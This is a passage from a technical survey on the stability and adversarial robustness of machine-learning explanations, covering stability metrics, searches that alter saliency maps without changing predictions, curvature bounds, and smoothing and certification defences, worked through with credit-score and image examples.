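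Lipschitz ratios don't suit explanations that are lists of facts. A list can't change gradually, so the ratio grows without limit near any point where the reported list changes. A better test is whether the old explanation is still valid for the new input. For example, "income and savings" is a sufficient reason for every approved applicant who has both, even if the program reports a different reason for some of them. Günther and colleagues similarly suggest explanations that come with an assurance that they hold throughout a neighbourhood of x.

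Research on counterfactuals has mostly measured the reported answer. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, define the instability of a counterfactual as

E[ d(CF(x), CF(x′)) ], averaged over random perturbed inputs x′,

where CF(x) is the counterfactual that the algorithm returns. They acknowledge that there may be several counterfactuals and assume that the algorithm's own ordering picks one. Their concern is fairness. Two applicants with similar finances might both be rejected, and one might learn that she needs a slightly higher income while the other learns that she needs a much higher income and several other improvements.

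Artelt and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound for nearest counterfactuals. If x′ is within ε of x, then

‖CF(x) − CF(x′)‖ ≤ 2ε + 2‖x − CF(x)‖.

When x and x′ have the same label, CF(x) is also a counterfactual for x′, so the nearest counterfactual to x′ is at most ε + ‖x − CF(x)‖ away. Adding the distances from CF(x) to x, from x to x′ and from x′ to CF(x′) then gives the bound. The bound doesn't shrink to zero with ε because a tiny change in the input can switch which decision boundary is nearest. If an applicant is midway between two boundaries, each at a distance of 3, such a change can move her nearest counterfactual by 6.

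For a linear classifier with d features and noise of variance 1 in each feature, Artelt and colleagues find that the expected squared distance between the counterfactuals of an input x and its noisy copy is d − 1. The nearest counterfactual is the point on the boundary closest to x, so it moves only with the part of the noise parallel to the boundary, which has d − 1 dimensions. They conclude that instability increases with the number of features. But the expected squared size of the noise is d, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the input does, which makes the counterfactuals of linear classifiers very stable relative to the change in the input.

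Laugel and colleagues doubt that such measures reveal a fault in the explainer. They describe three neighbouring inputs with very different counterfactuals. Two of the counterfactuals differ because their inputs are close to different parts of the decision boundary, and another difference comes from an irregularity in the classifier. In both cases the explainer finds the boundary correctly. They conclude that stability "still lacks a proper definition" for counterfactuals, which are supposed to be as local as possible.

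### When an explanation ought to change

A lender could give every applicant the same explanation, such as "your income", and get a perfect score on every measure above. Yeh et al. and Laugel et al. both raise this objection. A less obvious way to improve a score is to divide every attribution by 1,000, which also divides the Lipschitz ratio and maximum sensitivity by 1,000 but doesn't change the ranking of the features.

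Local robustness is therefore a strength in an explainer only if its explanations are also faithful. In the max example, an explainer that always returned (½, ½) would be perfectly robust, but it would misstate the model's slopes by halving the effect of the higher score and giving the lower score an effect it doesn't have. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues pair maximum sensitivity with a measure of how well the attributions predict changes in the model's output.

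A large change in the explanation can also be correct. A slightly better rating from the first agency would help the applicant with (1.00, 0.99) and do nothing for the applicant with (0.99, 1.00), so their gradients have to differ. Subhash and colleagues separate the sensitivity of the model from the sensitivity of its explanation. Here the gradient changes abruptly, but the output changes slowly because the larger of two numbers never changes by more than the larger of their two changes.

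Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explainer should be robust when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise, whose importance varies from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise. Someone using the classifier to learn about the objects needs only the features it relies on consistently, so the explainer may have to be more robust than the model. They therefore use their ratio only to compare explainers and don't name an ideal value for it.

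### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, respond to this problem by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. Two inputs can get the same label even though a neural network processes them very differently, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that their explanations should then differ. Write e and e′ for the attributions at x and x′, h and h′ for the values in a hidden layer of the network, and g and g′ for its raw output scores. The three measures are:

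- relative input stability: max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε_min)
- relative representation stability: max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(h − h′)/h‖, ε_min)
- relative output stability: max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖g − g′‖, ε_min)

The outer maximum runs over neighbours with the same label, and the divisions inside the norms are feature by feature. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stable explanations. Using percentage changes makes explainers with different scales comparable, so dividing all the attributions by 1,000 no longer improves the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an earlier version of the idea in their work on self-explaining networks, where the explanation may change by at most a constant times the change in a set of human-readable concepts, such as the strokes in a handwritten digit.

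The three measures can give very different results for the same pair of inputs. Suppose the lender adds the two credit scores and then counts the higher one again, so that f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + max(x₁, x₂). The output is 2.99 for both applicants, but the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The first attribution falls by 50% and the second rises by 100%, so the vector of relative changes has a norm of 1.12. A network can compute this function with direct connections from the inputs and one hidden unit, whose input x₁ − x₂ changes from 0.01 to −0.01.

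| Measure | Change in the denominator | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | 0.014 | 79 |
| Relative representation stability | 2 | 0.56 |
| Relative output stability | 0, replaced by ε_min (here 0.0001) | about 11,200 |

Relative to the change in the hidden unit, the explanation changed modestly, because the network had switched to a different calculation. Relative output stability compares the explanation's change with the change in the output instead. Since the score hadn't moved, it gives the gradient the worst stability rating, even though the gradient was correct for both applicants. The slopes at the two inputs are different, so equal outputs don't imply equal behaviour.

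The version that uses the hidden layer handles this case better, but it depends on how the network computes its output. Adding a hidden unit that has no effect on the output would change the score, even though the function and its gradients would stay the same. This version also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

All three measures divide by the original attributions, so they are undefined when any attribution is zero. This means they can't be applied to the original max example, where the gradient is (1, 0), and it is a problem for sparse explanations such as LIME's. Attributions close to zero are also a problem, because a change from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as much as a change from 0.1 to 0.3.

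Agarwal and colleagues also give an upper bound on relative input stability. The bound is relative representation stability multiplied by L₁‖h(x)‖/‖x‖, where L₁ limits how fast the hidden layer can change. The fraction should be ‖x‖/‖h(x)‖, but the last step of their proof inverts it. For the pair of applicants above, the actual relative input stability is 79, the published bound is about 0.006, and the corrected bound is 111. None of the values they measured in their experiments exceeded the published bound, but the example shows that it doesn't hold in general.

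In those experiments, Agarwal and colleagues tested six explainers and a random control on the German Credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets. They used 100 test inputs from each dataset and 50 perturbed copies of each input. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the measures based on the model's behaviour, by 12.7% on average. Because the maximum covers only 50 random copies, these scores can miss the worst change, as sampled maximum sensitivity can. An explainer that returned the same nonzero attributions for every input would have scored zero on all three measures, beating SmoothGrad.

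## Finding input changes that alter explanations, and the geometry behind them

With two credit scores, it is easy to see that a gradient explanation flips on the line where the scores are equal. A colour photograph can have 150,528 values, too many to find such places by eye, so a program has to search for the small input change that alters the explanation most. The search method depends on whether the program can differentiate the explanation with respect to the input.

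### Gradient steps on an explanation

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted a technique that researchers already used to trick classifiers into giving the wrong label. Their program works like this:

1. Choose a function that measures how far the explanation has moved.
2. For each pixel value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase that function, and move it by a fixed small step in that direction.
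3. If a value has moved by more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat 300 times, then return the version with the largest change in explanation among those that still get the original label.

The function in step 1 determines which change to the explanation the search optimizes for. One version lowers the total importance of the k pixels that ranked highest at the start. Another moves the explanation's centre of mass as far as possible, since viewers often focus there. A third raises the importance of a region the attacker picks, such as the cloud above a trailer truck.

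Step 2 needs the derivative of the explanation. If the explanation is a gradient, that derivative is the second derivative of the model, which in a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99) is (1, 0), and it stays (1, 0) after any tiny step. The program therefore has no direction to follow, even though the gradient changes to (0, 1) only 0.0071 away.

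The usual solution is to search on a smoothed copy of the network, which replaces each ReLU with

softplus_β(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt)).

For large β, this curve is almost ReLU with a rounded corner. With β = 100, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) becomes (0.73, 0.27), and it shifts towards the second score as the gap between the scores narrows. The search can now cross the line. At the input it finds, the original network's gradient also flips to (0, 1).

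Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, use the same trick with a more ambitious aim. They choose a target explanation T in advance and look for an input x′ that minimises

‖E(f, x′) − T‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where f(x) is the vector of outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second penalises any change in the outputs, which is stricter than requiring the same label, and γ sets the balance between the two. The formula has no term that keeps x′ close to x. The search simply starts at x, and the researchers measured afterwards how similar the two images were.

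Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid the smoothed copy by explaining the log-probability of a class instead of its raw score. If zⱼ is the raw score of class j and pⱼ its probability, the gradient for class i is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ.

Between kinks, the gradients of the raw scores are constant but the probabilities still change, so the second derivative is generally not zero. This makes the search simpler, and it runs on the model people actually use. However, the search direction depends only on how the probabilities change, not on where the next kink is, so the search could miss a large change just beyond a kink.

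### Searching without derivatives

LIME and SHAP explanations usually can't be differentiated with respect to the input, because both methods query the model as a black box, and the model may be a random forest, whose output is constant between splits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, with 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP. They allowed each feature to vary by up to 0.1.

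Forty evaluations may be enough to find a nearby input with a very different explanation in a table with a dozen columns, but in an image even 200 leave almost every direction untried.

### What the early searches found

In one example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's search started from a photograph of a bull mastiff and found a version that looks almost identical. The network's probability for the correct breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map, which shows the gradient at each pixel, was very different. Searching images of this size was too slow to repeat many times, so this is one of a few examples and not an average. On handwritten digits, they found that even Gaussian noise, added without any search, could change explanations while barely affecting the predicted probability. The changes were largest for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures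 how the score responds.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran a larger test, on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. As a control, they randomly added or subtracted 8 from every pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For all three explainers, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

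Changes of the same size found by search reduced the overlap much further, without significantly changing the network's confidence. Explanations from integrated gradients were the hardest to alter.

Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the explanations. Noise can change which pixels rank in the top 1,000 without changing that shape much, because those pixels are about 2% of the picture and pixels with similar scores can easily swap places. The shift in the centre of mass was the measure that best matched visible change, and the search designed to maximise this shift also produced the most noticeable changes.

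They found the same weakness in influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training images contributed most to it. For 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, a change of size 8 found by search left, on average, only two of the original five most influential training images in the top five. Random noise of about size 10 reduced the rank correlation only to 0.8, so the effect here came mostly from choosing the change by search.

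Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose the new explanation. For each of six explainers, they ran their search on 100 random ImageNet photographs, using the VGG-16 network. Each target was the explanation of another photograph. In one case, they gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another, they made the explanation spell out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. The predicted label stayed the same for every image, and the median change in the network's outputs was on the order of 0.001. The search worked about as well on three other networks and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

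The six explainers included gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. These three gave identical results on every run in the tests on security software, but that did not protect them against this kind of attack.

These attacks require control over only the input, while others alter the model. For example, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) mentions that Heo and co-authors (2019) trained models to produce misleading attributions. The 2026 paper studies changes to the input in models that combine images and text.

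### Why a small change is enough

For a small change δ, the gradient changes by approximately

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at x. In a linear model H is zero, so no change to the input can affect the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore start from the simplest nonlinear case, f(x) = g(w·x), which is a weighted sum passed through a curve g. The gradient is g′(w·x)w and the Hessian is g″(w·x)wwᵀ. Dividing the change in feature i's gradient by the gradient itself gives

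(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

If each feature can change by at most ε, w·δ is largest when every feature moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The total is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the d weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, the total is ε√d, or 388ε for the colour photograph. With random signs, most of the effects cancel and the typical total is only ε. The searched change therefore makes w·δ about 388 times as large as noise of the same size per pixel typically does.

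This calculation shows how changes too small to see can add up, but the model is too simple to show an explanation changing while the prediction stays the same. The relative change is identical for every feature, so the whole gradient grows or shrinks and the ranking stays the same. Under Ghorbani and colleagues' measure, which divides each score by the total, the explanation would not change. They also point out that in this model, the same direction most affects both the explanation and the prediction.

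Two units are enough to separate the two effects. Suppose a model has one unit for the top half of a picture and one for the bottom half:

f = log(1 + eᵃ) + log(1 + eᵇ),

where a is the sum of the pixel values in the top half divided by √(d/2), and b is the same for the bottom half. For a uniform grey picture with every value at 0, a and b are both 0, the output is 1.386, and all the pixels have the same gradient. Now brighten the top half until a = 0.916 and darken the bottom half until b = −1.946. The output is still 1.386, but the gradient at each top pixel is 5.7 times the gradient at each bottom pixel.

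With 150,528 values, this requires increasing each value in the top half by 0.0033 and decreasing each value in the bottom half by 0.0071. If black and white are 1 apart, both changes are smaller than two of the 255 steps between them. With only eight values, the same shift requires an increase of 0.46 and a decrease of 0.97, which anyone would notice. The straight-line distance is 2.15 in both cases. Dimension matters here because people judge the change pixel by pixel, which is also how the L∞ distance measures it.

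The comparison also assumes that the squares of each unit's weights add up to the same total however many features there are. Ghorbani and colleagues justify a similar assumption by pointing to how the data is preprocessed and how large weights are penalized in training. They found that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs, as expected from the argument, but they used a different network for each dataset.

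### Curvature and distance

In the two-unit example, the explanation changed along a path where the output stayed at 1.386. The inputs that share an output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient turns sharply over a short distance, the surface must be strongly curved.

Dombrowski and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and p₀ be two nearby inputs with equal output. Then

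‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d_g(p, p₀) ≤ βC d_g(p, p₀).

λ_max is the strongest curvature anywhere on the nearby part of the surface. The distance d_g is the length of the shortest path from p to p₀ that stays on the surface. β is the softplus parameter, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The proof idea is that at each step along the path, the gradient's direction can turn no faster than the strongest curvature allows.

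For the grey picture, the strongest curvature is 0.354 and the path is 2.19 long, so the theorem limits the change in the explanation to 0.77. The actual change is 0.60. If the two units used softplus with β = 100 instead of β = 1, the surface would have the same shape but be 100 times smaller. The strongest curvature would be 35, and changing each pixel by a hundredth as much would shift the explanation by the same amount. As β grows further, the units approach ReLU, the corner becomes sharp, and the theorem's limit goes to infinity.

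Two pictures that look the same may be much farther apart along a folded surface than in a straight line, which allows their gradients to be very different. The theorem also suggests a remedy, since a smaller β reduces the curvature.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The network uses softplus units, so a ReLU network is covered only through a smooth approximation.
- The two inputs have exactly the same output for the predicted class, whereas the experiments kept it only approximately the same.
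- The nearby part of the surface is in one piece, and the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum on it.
- The explanation is the plain gradient, scaled to length 1.

The theorem also gives only an upper limit on how much the explanation can change. Strong curvature allows a large change but does not guarantee one, and two arrows of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so any limit above 2 is uninformative. The experiments are therefore the main evidence that real networks are vulnerable, and the theorem offers a reason why.

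The theorem also does not cover SHAP, which compares outputs at inputs that may be far apart, so the bend in the surface next to x matters much less. In the example of the two credit scores, SHAP hardly changed across the line where the gradient flipped.

### Fragile network or faulty explainer?

If a tiny change to a photograph of a truck moves the explanation to a cloud, Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than to the explainer. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is to each pixel at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the change. The maps differ because the network's sensitivities differ.

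For gradients, this is hard to dispute. In the two-unit model, the top and bottom halves have equal slopes at the first picture and very unequal slopes at the second. But "fragile" is a slightly misleading word for a network whose output hasn't changed, because people who only use the predictions aren't affected. The change matters to anyone who uses the slopes to understand why the network predicted "truck". If an attacker can make the map of slopes show a written sentence, the map is a poor guide to the reason for the prediction, even if every slope in it is correct.

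The defence also holds only if the explainer computes its quantity exactly. LIME and the sampled versions of SHAP return estimates, so part of the difference between two explanations may be sampling error introduced by the explainer.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish between debugging a model and studying what it models, and that distinction applies here too. An engineer debugging the truck classifier should want to see the cloud, but a doctor using a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy needs an explanation that holds across similar images.

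That distinction does not settle whether to change the network or the way the explanation is calculated. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the problem to the network's curvature, but their proposed fix smooths only the calculation of the explanation and leaves the network unchanged.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the robustness of attributions with the robustness of the network's predictions. It proposes a measure that considers differences in output when deciding which inputs count as similar, so an explainer doesn't get a bad score merely because the prediction changed. The measure can't settle the dispute about gradients, though, because the two grey pictures have identical outputs and their gradients still differ.

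Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no attribution method can in general be both robust and "recourse sensitive", which roughly means that the attribution shows the user a change that would help her. They give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

Suppose a lender approves loans of up to £5,000 under one scheme and loans of at least £15,000 under another, and rejects everything in between. An applicant who asks for £6,000 should ask for less, so the attribution for the amount should be negative. One who asks for £14,000 should ask for more, so the attribution should be positive. Somewhere between them, the attribution must either jump from negative to positive or pass through zero. If it jumps, it isn't robust, and if it passes through zero, an applicant at that point gets no useful advice, even if she could easily change the amount in either direction.

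### Measurements on newer models

According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction. This is fair for gradient-based and related explanations of convolutional image classifiers, but there is less evidence for newer architectures and other kinds of data.

Mehrpanah and colleagues ran the closest recent equivalent of the early searches, comparing ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention, in which each patch draws on the others with weights that add up to 1. The score is the largest distance the search found between the original and new gradients, each scaled to length 1, minus a penalty for changing the log-probabilities. It runs from 0 to about 2. With standard training, the average score was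 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.11 for the transformer. If the penalty is negligible, the gradients turned by about 36 and 6 degrees, respectively.

These figures don't show that transformers are safer in general. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, where the transformer reached 67% accuracy, against 77% for ResNet-50. They also replaced the transformer's usual smooth units with ReLUs, and did not test large pretrained transformers. A higher learning rate alone lowered ResNet-50's figure from 0.61 to 0.10, so the training settings can matter as much as the architecture.

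The curvature argument doesn't apply to attention weights, which people often use instead of gradients to explain transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that how much these weights can change depends on how concentrated they can become. If a layer can only spread its attention evenly, an attacker can't change the weights. If it can put all its weight on one patch, an attacker may be able to shift that weight to another patch, which changes the attention map by a distance of 1.41. Higher learning rates allow more concentrated attention, so they tended to make attention maps less stable even though they made gradients more stable.

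Two works from 2025 are consistent with the early studies. *eXIAA* (2025) altered explanations of ImageNet classifiers with several architectures, while the average change in confidence in the original class was mostly below 5%. That is a looser standard than Dombrowski and colleagues' change of about 0.001. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction study, also describes the explanations of standard vision transformers as vulnerable to small perturbations.

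*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tested pretrained networks, including ViT-B/16, on a much larger scale. It applied five ordinary changes, such as a 15-degree rotation and heavy JPEG compression, to about 70,000 images and kept only the cases where the predicted class stayed the same. On ImageNet, the top 100 values of integrated gradients before and after a change had a Jaccard overlap of 0.06. Grad-CAM, which enlarges a coarse map from a late layer, scored 0.31.

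This tests everyday robustness rather than the worst small change, because the changes were not found by search and some were large. The added noise, for example, had a standard deviation of about 38 on the 0-to-255 scale. Rotation also moves the object, and the explanation was not rotated back before the comparison, so a map that correctly followed the object would still score lower. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The highest retention rates listed for the five changes would allow an average of at most 41% for ImageNet, but the reported average is 63%. The ranking of the explainers may hold despite such errors, but the exact values need confirmation.

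There seems to be no adequate measurement for language models. The nearest is *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which scores each layer's influence on the loss and compares the scores for ordinary and adversarial texts. It doesn't measure attributions for individual words or hold the output constant. The search is also harder with text, because a program has to swap whole words or characters instead of changing a value by 0.01, and someone then has to decide whether the new sentence still means the same. For models that combine images and text, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* describes the security of explanations as largely underexplored.

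SHAP on tabular data has a similar gap, although lenders are more likely to use it than saliency maps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched tabular data for nearby inputs with very different explanations, using random forests and 200 test points per dataset. But their search had a small budget, did not hold the prediction constant, and did not separate out the variation between runs.

In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) use a program called DiCE to generate plausible counterfactuals for each person in four datasets common in fairness research. They run it with several random seeds, pool the results, remove duplicates, keep the K nearest and measure how much each feature's SHAP score differs from the original. This compares each person with realistic people instead of adding arbitrary noise. They apply the method to logistic regression,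 a neural network and several tree-based models. All the explanations share one background, which removes a source of variation between runs.

But a counterfactual has a different prediction by definition, so its explanation should differ too. Because the two explanations share a background, the changes in the SHAP scores must add up to the change in output. If the output rises from −0.4 to 0.3, the scores must rise by 0.7 in total. Even logistic regression, whose raw output has the same slopes everywhere, would show some "fragility" on this measure. The method can show which features and groups of people have the largest shifts near the decision boundary, but not how far an explanation can change while the decision stays the same.

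A direct test would search a small neighbourhood of an input for the largest change in SHAP scores while keeping the model's output within a narrow tolerance. It would also eliminate variation between runs, which is feasible for a model with ten features because a program can evaluate all 1,024 coalitions against a fixed background.

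## Making explanations robust, and proving that they are

Gradient explanations can change abruptly because ReLU networks have kinks. A developer can either smooth out the kinks just for computing the explanation, or train a smoother model from the start. Testing can't guarantee that either method works, because a search that finds no damaging change to the input may have missed one, so a guarantee requires a proof. Some proofs limit how far an explanation can move when the input changes slightly, and others show that the explanation remains a true description of the model.

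### Averaging over noise and rounding the kinks

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at x with its average over noisy copies of x:

E[∇f(x + ε)], where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each feature.

In the example with two credit scores, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) changes from (1, 0) for the applicant at (1.00, 0.99) to (0, 1) for the applicant at (0.99, 1.00). With noise of σ = 0.1, the first applicant's second score is the higher one in 47% of the noisy copies, so her average gradient is (0.53, 0.47). The other applicant's is (0.47, 0.53). Averaging reduces the distance between the two explanations from 1.41 to 0.08.

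However, a program must estimate this average from a limited number of copies. With 50 copies, two runs on the same applicant typically differ by about 0.14, which is more than the difference between the two applicants. SmoothGrad therefore improves local robustness but makes explanations somewhat less repeatable, unless the program draws many more copies.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose beta-smoothing, which needs no random draws. It computes the explanation on a copy of the network in which softplus units with a small β replace the ReLUs. For the max function, the copy is

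f_β(x) = (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂)).

With β = 10, the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) is (0.525, 0.475), and the ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input falls from 100 to about 5. No pair of inputs to this function has a ratio above β/2. Halving β therefore halves the worst case, which is consistent with the curvature bound.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and beta-smoothing are equivalent for a network with one ReLU, g(x) = ReLU(w·x). The gradient is w if w·x is positive and zero if it is negative, so its average over noisy copies of x is w times the probability that w·x is positive after the noise is added. Suppose the noise along w follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell curve close to the normal one, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. This probability is then an S-shaped function of w·x that exactly matches the slope of a softplus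 unit. The average is therefore the gradient of the softplus network with parameter β/‖w‖, so beta-smoothing gives the result SmoothGrad would give with infinitely many copies.

The theorem doesn't extend to deeper networks, for which Dombrowski and colleagues report only that beta-smoothing and SmoothGrad produce similar-looking maps. Beta-smoothing takes less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50. When the researchers lowered β on a manipulated image, the original explanation reappeared, and adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but both methods were much more robust to such attacks than their unsmoothed versions.

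However, the explanation now describes a slightly different function. At (1.00, 0.99), f₁₀ returns 1.064 where the model returns 1.00, and its gradient gives almost half the weight to a score that has no effect on the model there. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well for their image networks, but the right value depends on the scale of the units' inputs. For the credit scores, β = 1 would be far too low. The smoothed output at (1.00, 0.99) would be 1.69, and even an applicant at (1.00, 0.50), who is nowhere near the kink, would get the explanation (0.62, 0.38) instead of (1, 0).

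For larger changes in a score, though, the smoothed gradient can be more accurate. If the second agency raises the first applicant's score by 0.10, the model's output rises from 1.00 to 1.09. The exact gradient predicts no rise, while the smoothed one predicts a rise of 0.0475. If the agency raises the score by 0.01 or less, the exact gradient is right and the smoothed one is wrong. A developer who smooths the gradient chooses the size of change that the explanation describes, and the reader needs to know that size.

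Smoothing also doesn't help an applicant who is told only her most important feature, because the order of the two scores still reverses at the line x₁ = x₂, 0.0071 away from her.

### Training a smoother model

The alternative is to change the model, so that the explanation is stable without describing some other function. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed their self-explaining networks for this purpose. The model has the form

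f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x),

where the h's are a small number of concepts, or simply the input features, and a neural network computes the weights θ. The weights are the explanation. Because they depend on x, this form alone guarantees very little. The max function, for example, can be written with the weights (max(x₁, x₂)/x₁, 0), which always give the first score all the credit. At (0.50, 1.00) they are (2, 0), although only the second score matters there.

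Training therefore adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

λ ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖,

where J_h contains the derivatives of the concepts. The penalty is large when the weights differ from the model's real slopes. At (0.50, 1.00) the gradient is (0, 1), so the misleading weights would incur a penalty of 2.24λ. If the concepts are the features themselves, the gap between gradient and weights comes entirely from changes in the weights as x changes, so the penalty discourages weights that change quickly. It is an indirect method, since changes in several weights can cancel out.

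On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one, which means about 130 errors instead of 89 on the 10,000 test images. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but the penalty often raised accuracy slightly, probably because it reduced overfitting. In one comparison, two COMPAS defendants differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American, and the penalised model gave them more consistent explanations than the unpenalised one. All of these networks are small, so the effect on accuracy could be quite different for a large modern classifier.

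A curvature penalty targets the cause more directly by adding the magnitude of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to the training loss. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, this matrix has about 22.7 billion entries, so a program has to estimate its magnitude by multiplying it by a few random vectors. The network also needs smooth units such as softplus, for the same reason that the searches for damaging changes did.

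The two-score example shows that such a penalty can replace a loss of faithfulness with a loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender adopts f₁₀ as its model. The gradient is then perfectly faithful and its ratio never exceeds 5, but an applicant with two equal scores gets a result 0.069 higher than either score. In this family of functions, the largest error is 0.35 divided by the largest ratio, so halving the largest ratio doubles the largest error. Other models may lose less accuracy. Raising only the learning rate made Mehrpanah and colleagues' ResNet-50 much more stable, which suggests that some curvature comes from how a network is trained and not from the task.

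Adversarial training, a common defence against attacks on predictions, trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, but it does little to protect explanations. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the gradient maps of two MNIST classifiers and measured how many of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one, compared with 25% by chance. The small difference makes sense because an attack on an explanation leaves the predicted label unchanged. When they trained a network against attacks on the explanation itself, the overlap rose above 80%, but they measured this against one attack, and a stronger search might reduce the overlap further.

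### Limiting how far an explanation can move

Levine and colleagues wanted a limit on how much an explanation can change that no search could exceed. They start with any explainer h that gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and average its scores over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, as SmoothGrad does. Let h̄ᵢ(x) be the averaged score of pixel i, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Their key lemma is that Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ(x)) can change by at most ρ/σ when the input moves by a straight-line distance of ρ. This holds for any network, however abruptly its gradient changes, because averaging limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves.

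To compare two pixels, assume the worst, which is that the higher one falls by ρ/σ while the lower one rises by ρ/σ. Pixel i is then certain to stay at least as high as pixel j if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ(x)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄ⱼ(x).

For example, with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel with a score of 0.90 can't fall behind any pixel with a score below 0.75.

The same test gives a guarantee for the top K pixels. If the i-th pixel passes the test against the (2K − i)-th, at least i of the top K remain there after a change. For example, let K = 10 and suppose the 8th-ranked pixel passes against the 12th. If fewer than eight of the original top ten remained, at least three other pixels would have entered the top ten. At most two of them could come from ranks 11 and 12, so at least one must have ranked 13th or lower and overtaken one of the original top eight. The test rules that out, so at least eight remain.

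We can check the method on the two credit scores, where SmoothGrad gives the first applicant 0.53 and 0.47. These two values are 0.141 apart on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and with σ = 0.1 the input has to move at least 0.0071 to close that gap. The line where their order swaps is exactly that far away, so the guarantee could not be stronger here.

The guarantee is much weaker for photographs. A program can only estimate each averaged score, and the proof has to allow for the error. With the usual 50 noisy copies of a photograph, one pixel's score has to exceed another's by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduces the allowance for error to 0.031 on each side. Even then, there was no useful guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad.

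Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the highest-ranked fraction of pixels in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's score is then the share of copies in which it is set to 1. If each copy has K/2 such pixels, the scores add up to K/2, so at most K pixels can have a score of ½ or more. With enough copies and an input change much smaller than the noise, a pixel set to 1 in at least half of the copies is therefore practically certain to stay in the top K. The drawback is that the map no longer shows how steep the slopes are.

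The guarantees on ImageNet photographs cover changes with a straight-line length of up to 0.03, where black and white are 1 apart. A change of that length, spread evenly over all 150,528 values in an image, moves each value by about a fiftieth of one of the 255 brightness steps. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for changes that could move every value by eight steps, which gives a length of about 12, or 400 times the guaranteed radius. The method also resisted attacks larger than the proof covers, but no better than a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, which had no useful guarantee.

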